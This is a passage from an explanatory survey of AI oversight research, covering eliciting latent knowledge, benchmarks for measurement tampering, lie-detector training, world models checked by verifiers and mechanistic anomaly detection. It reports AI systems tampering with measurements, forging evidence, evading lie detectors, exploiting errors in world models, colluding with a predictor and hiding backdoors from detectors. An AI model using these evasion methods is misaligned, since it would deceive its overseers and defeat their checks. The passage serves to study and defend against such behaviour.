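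One strategy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the operator knows of 100 flaws in the camera's software and exploits one, while a viewer checks for three others. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the label wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough viewer, who checks for all 100 flaws, gets it right. The second reporter still fails when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows.

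Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a translator seems to need only a dictionary. However, the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on people. If the simulator takes 10 million bits to specify and the dictionary takes 1 million, the penalty favours the translator. If the predictor represents the room as individual atoms, the dictionary might take 20 million bits, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

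A subtler strategy uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to work out where the diamond is before it can work out what the camera will show. A translator can therefore stop early, while a simulator needs the predicted footage, so developers could penalise reporters that use late results. The counterexample is a robber who first disables the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is disabled, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the robber will take it. A reporter can therefore stop even earlier than an honest one by answering "safe" as soon as the predictor has determined either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is.

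The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reject any reporter whose internal calculations would help to predict what people will believe. This targets the right difference, but developers would need a test for such calculations, and training would then favour reporters that pass the test, including any that disguise the calculations.

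These counterexamples show that each strategy can fail, but not that it would usually fail for a real network. In 2021, Christiano gave about even odds that a solution for the worst case exists. The team considered penalties on computing time more promising than penalties on complexity, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

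### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of the problem experimentally. Each example has several measurements meant to indicate whether some outcome occurred. On a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements are always right. On a larger untrusted set, they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome didn't occur. A detector has to distinguish these "fake positives" from real positives without any correct labels from the untrusted set.

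| Dataset | Measurements | A fake positive | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of a simulated vault | Code removes the diamond and rewrites the functions that report on it | AUROC of 0.93 |
| Generated stories | An auditor's three checks on whether an AI met its profit target | The AI forges the bank's website | Better than simple methods, far from perfect |
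| Text properties | Whether a revised text has three features | Unrelated instructions add the same features | Better than simple methods, well below a detector trained on correct labels |
| Function correctness | Results of software tests | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and every test uses equal numbers | No better than simple methods |

The most successful method, which Roger and colleagues call probing for evidence of tampering, relies on failed attempts at tampering. If a robber fakes the shine of the diamond but forgets the hardness, the measurements disagree. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to distinguish examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted ones. They applied the probe to examples where every measurement was positive,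 hoping that successful tampering would produce a similar internal state. On the diamond data, they could choose a threshold without labels by fitting two bell curves to the probe's scores. They aimed to miss 5% of fake positives and missed 3.8%.

No method helped on the dataset closest to current practice, whose fake positives are much like the fake bug fixes discussed earlier. The failure may be due more to the dataset than to the methods. The language model predicted individual test results poorly (AUROC 0.77), so its internal state may not have represented whether the function was correct. The data also lacked the strong evidence that botched tampering leaves behind.

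Nobody optimised anything against these detectors. Roger and colleagues point out that a policy trained on such measurements has an incentive to leave no evidence of tampering, so the inconsistent examples the probe learns from would become scarce. Developers could replace them with examples written by people, or train a separate model to tamper in a safe environment, but the tampering in these examples may differ from what the policy eventually does.

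Developers can sometimes detect tampering from a transcript alone, without reading internal states. In the benchmark by Quan and colleagues, the four stronger language models detected reward tampering from text almost perfectly. They did worst on a small group of examples where an agent exploited its environment.

### Training against a lie detector

Probes can be very accurate when no model has been optimized to evade them. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites lie detectors with an AUROC above 0.99 on data like their training data. The paper then tests whether such a detector still works when training rewards lies that it misses.

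They built about 65,000 examples in which an assistant has a list of facts and a user asks about one of them. In one, a finance chief asks whether an app's recommendations have had any problems, and the assistant's instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The example includes an answer that admits this and one that denies it. The lie detector was a linear classifier that read one middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on correct labels for 5% of the examples.

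The detector then helped to label the remaining examples. Simulated labellers valued a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, lying at random earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, so it beats honesty only when the detector catches less than a third of lies. But a policy that learns which lies go undetected can earn 2 every time by telling only those.

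Some policies learned to evade the detector. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the policy generates its own answers during training, the share of deceptive answers exceeded 85% in some conditions. GRPO produced honest policies when the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. With DPO, which learned from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. This supports the view that policies find the detector's errors through exploration, by trying new kinds of lie and learning which ones work.

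The detector always read the internal state of the original model, not the policy, as the original model processed an answer. A policy could therefore evade the detector only by changing what it wrote. If developers train against a detector that reads the policy's own internal state, the policy might also learn to represent its lies differently. This experiment doesn't test that possibility.

Every lie in the data contradicted text that a person could read, and the detector learned from correct labels. The experiment is therefore evidence about cases where someone could check each answer but doing so would be too expensive. It is weaker evidence about the vault, where nobody can supply the labels and a probe might learn to recognise what people would call a lie instead of actual lies.

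### World models with a specification and a verifier

Another approach is to build the judge from explicit parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its environment, a safety specification states a property the AI must satisfy, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

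For the vault, the specification could refer directly to the diamond's position. A plan that only doctored the footage would then fail, provided that the world model represented the theft. The model doesn't have to describe everything, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. If tests suggest that a door resists a drill for 10 to 20 minutes, the model could allow any time above 5. A plan that is safe for every time in that range is safe for the real door if the real time is in the range. If the range is too wide, though, the verifier will reject every plan.

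When people write the world model themselves, they know what its variables mean and don't need a reporter, but they can't write one for most situations where they would like to use a capable AI. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. The paper mainly sets out a research programme, though it cites work on measuring the error of such abstractions and on guaranteeing that a change to a policy is safe. Learning the symbols brings back part of the reporter's problem, because someone has to establish that the symbol for "diamond in the vault" is true only when the diamond is there.

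*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would be highly intelligent but not an agent. The paper defines agency by intelligence, affordances (the means to act in the world) and goal-directedness, and the Scientist AI would lack the last two. It could help people with research or serve as a guardrail around an agent, for example by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability were too high.

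A predictor without goals has no incentive to mislead, which removes one serious worry about using an AI as a judge. But the agent whose actions the guardrail checks does have goals, and if its training or planning favours actions that the guardrail allows, it will tend to find those whose danger the predictor underestimates.

### Errors in the world model and in the specification

The main objection to all these designs is that a planner can exploit errors in the world model. A verifier's proof is about the model, so it applies to the world only to the extent that the model is accurate. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan of 100 steps has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. If the model's probability for any event can be off by 0.1 percentage points at each step, the errors can add up to 10 percentage points, and the true chance of harm could be just over 10%. Even this calculation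 requires a limit on the model's error for the plan the search selects. Accuracy in ordinary situations doesn't provide that limit, for the same reason that a reward model's average error doesn't limit its error on the outputs an optimizer selects.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors in a system's observations, memory or predictions can carry through to its decisions and persist when it updates. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that a system that selects plans by their predicted appearance may corrupt its sensors if that is easier than achieving the goal. A system that selects plans by a world model's predictions may likewise exploit a flaw in the model.

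A separate objection is that some goals are hard to specify. Engineers can define "the diamond is in the vault" fairly precisely, but "nobody suffers serious harm" requires something to decide which predicted states count as harm. If a learned classifier decides, it is another judge, so the argument about a perfect signal and a flawed copy applies to it too.

The usual reply is to ask only simple questions about the predicted world. Christiano and colleagues think that mundane, unambiguous facts may be enough, such as whether people are safe and still able to make their own choices later. People could then settle harder questions about value for themselves. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant, where overseers could prevent many problems by knowing whether the plant generates the electricity or the AI buys it elsewhere and resells it. Asking only simple questions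 makes the specification much easier to write, but it works best for concrete results that appear soon. It would help less with an AI doing research, where people may not be able to tell whether an intermediate result is any good.

### Acting only where the models agree

Roger and colleagues also suggest a way to stop a planner from exploiting errors in its world model. Developers could have the same AI predict the consequences of its plans, and keep training those predictions on what actually happens. The AI then can't deliberately exploit a gap between its best guess and the truth, because if it knew of the gap, its best guess would be different. This is a reasonable answer to deliberate exploitation, but a search could still select an overrated plan by accident, as in the optimiser's curse. Roger and colleagues add that the predictions could still fail in rare cases, and that those cases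 might coincide with attempts to take control, for instance if the predictor and the policy colluded.

A more cautious rule is to act only when the world model's predictions are sufficiently certain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for a set of world models or a distribution over them, so a verifier can check a plan against every model that fits the evidence. Suppose 20 models fit equally well. For some plan, 19 of them put the chance of disaster at 0.01% and one puts it at 60%. The average is about 3%, so a system with a limit of 0.1% would reject the plan. To get past this rule, a planner has to find a dangerous plan for which nearly all the models predict a low chance of disaster.

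Fooling several world models at once is harder than fooling one, but models trained on the same data may share their worst errors, as the reward models in ensembles often did. Requiring the models to agree also blocks many good plans, since the most useful ones may involve situations where the models have little evidence and disagree. Developers can reduce this problem by running experiments to find out which models are wrong, at least where the experiments are safe.

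### Flagging outcomes that look normal for an unusual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes a way to detect tampering without anyone having to understand it or judge how good or bad the outcome is. The detector checks whether a diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. In trusted examples, it appears because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but this explanation no longer holds. It fails even if the fake is a perfect replica, because the original atoms didn't stay in place.

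This method checks how the model arrives at its prediction, whereas a general novelty penalty depends on how strange the input is. The method therefore accepts a strange input if the model handles it normally, and can flag an ordinary-looking input if the model doesn't.

The method would still flag some good outcomes. Suppose a blood test usually returns to normal because a patient's own immune system has cleared an infection. The method would flag a new drug that cures the infection in another way, as well as a drug that only interferes with the test. People would have to investigate both, and the warnings are useful only if they have time to do so. The Alignment Research Center notes that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

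The larger obstacle is that the detector needs a precise account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, and in 2022 the organisation didn't have an adequate one. It also thought that finding such explanations for real networks might be impossible.

Simpler detectors have worked in easy cases. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes language models trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". A simple anomaly detector distinguished the two kinds of behaviour with an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 for the models that had learned the difference most strongly. This case was easy because the researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave differently, and nothing in the training encouraged the Bob answers to resemble the Alice answers inside the model.

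The 2022 proposal includes a harder test that would add this pressure. A defender first commits to a detection method. An attacker who knows the method then trains a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and tries to make the triggered behaviour look normal to the detector. The defender only has to pick out the triggered inputs from a mix that includes ordinary ones, which should be far easier than finding the trigger from the model alone.
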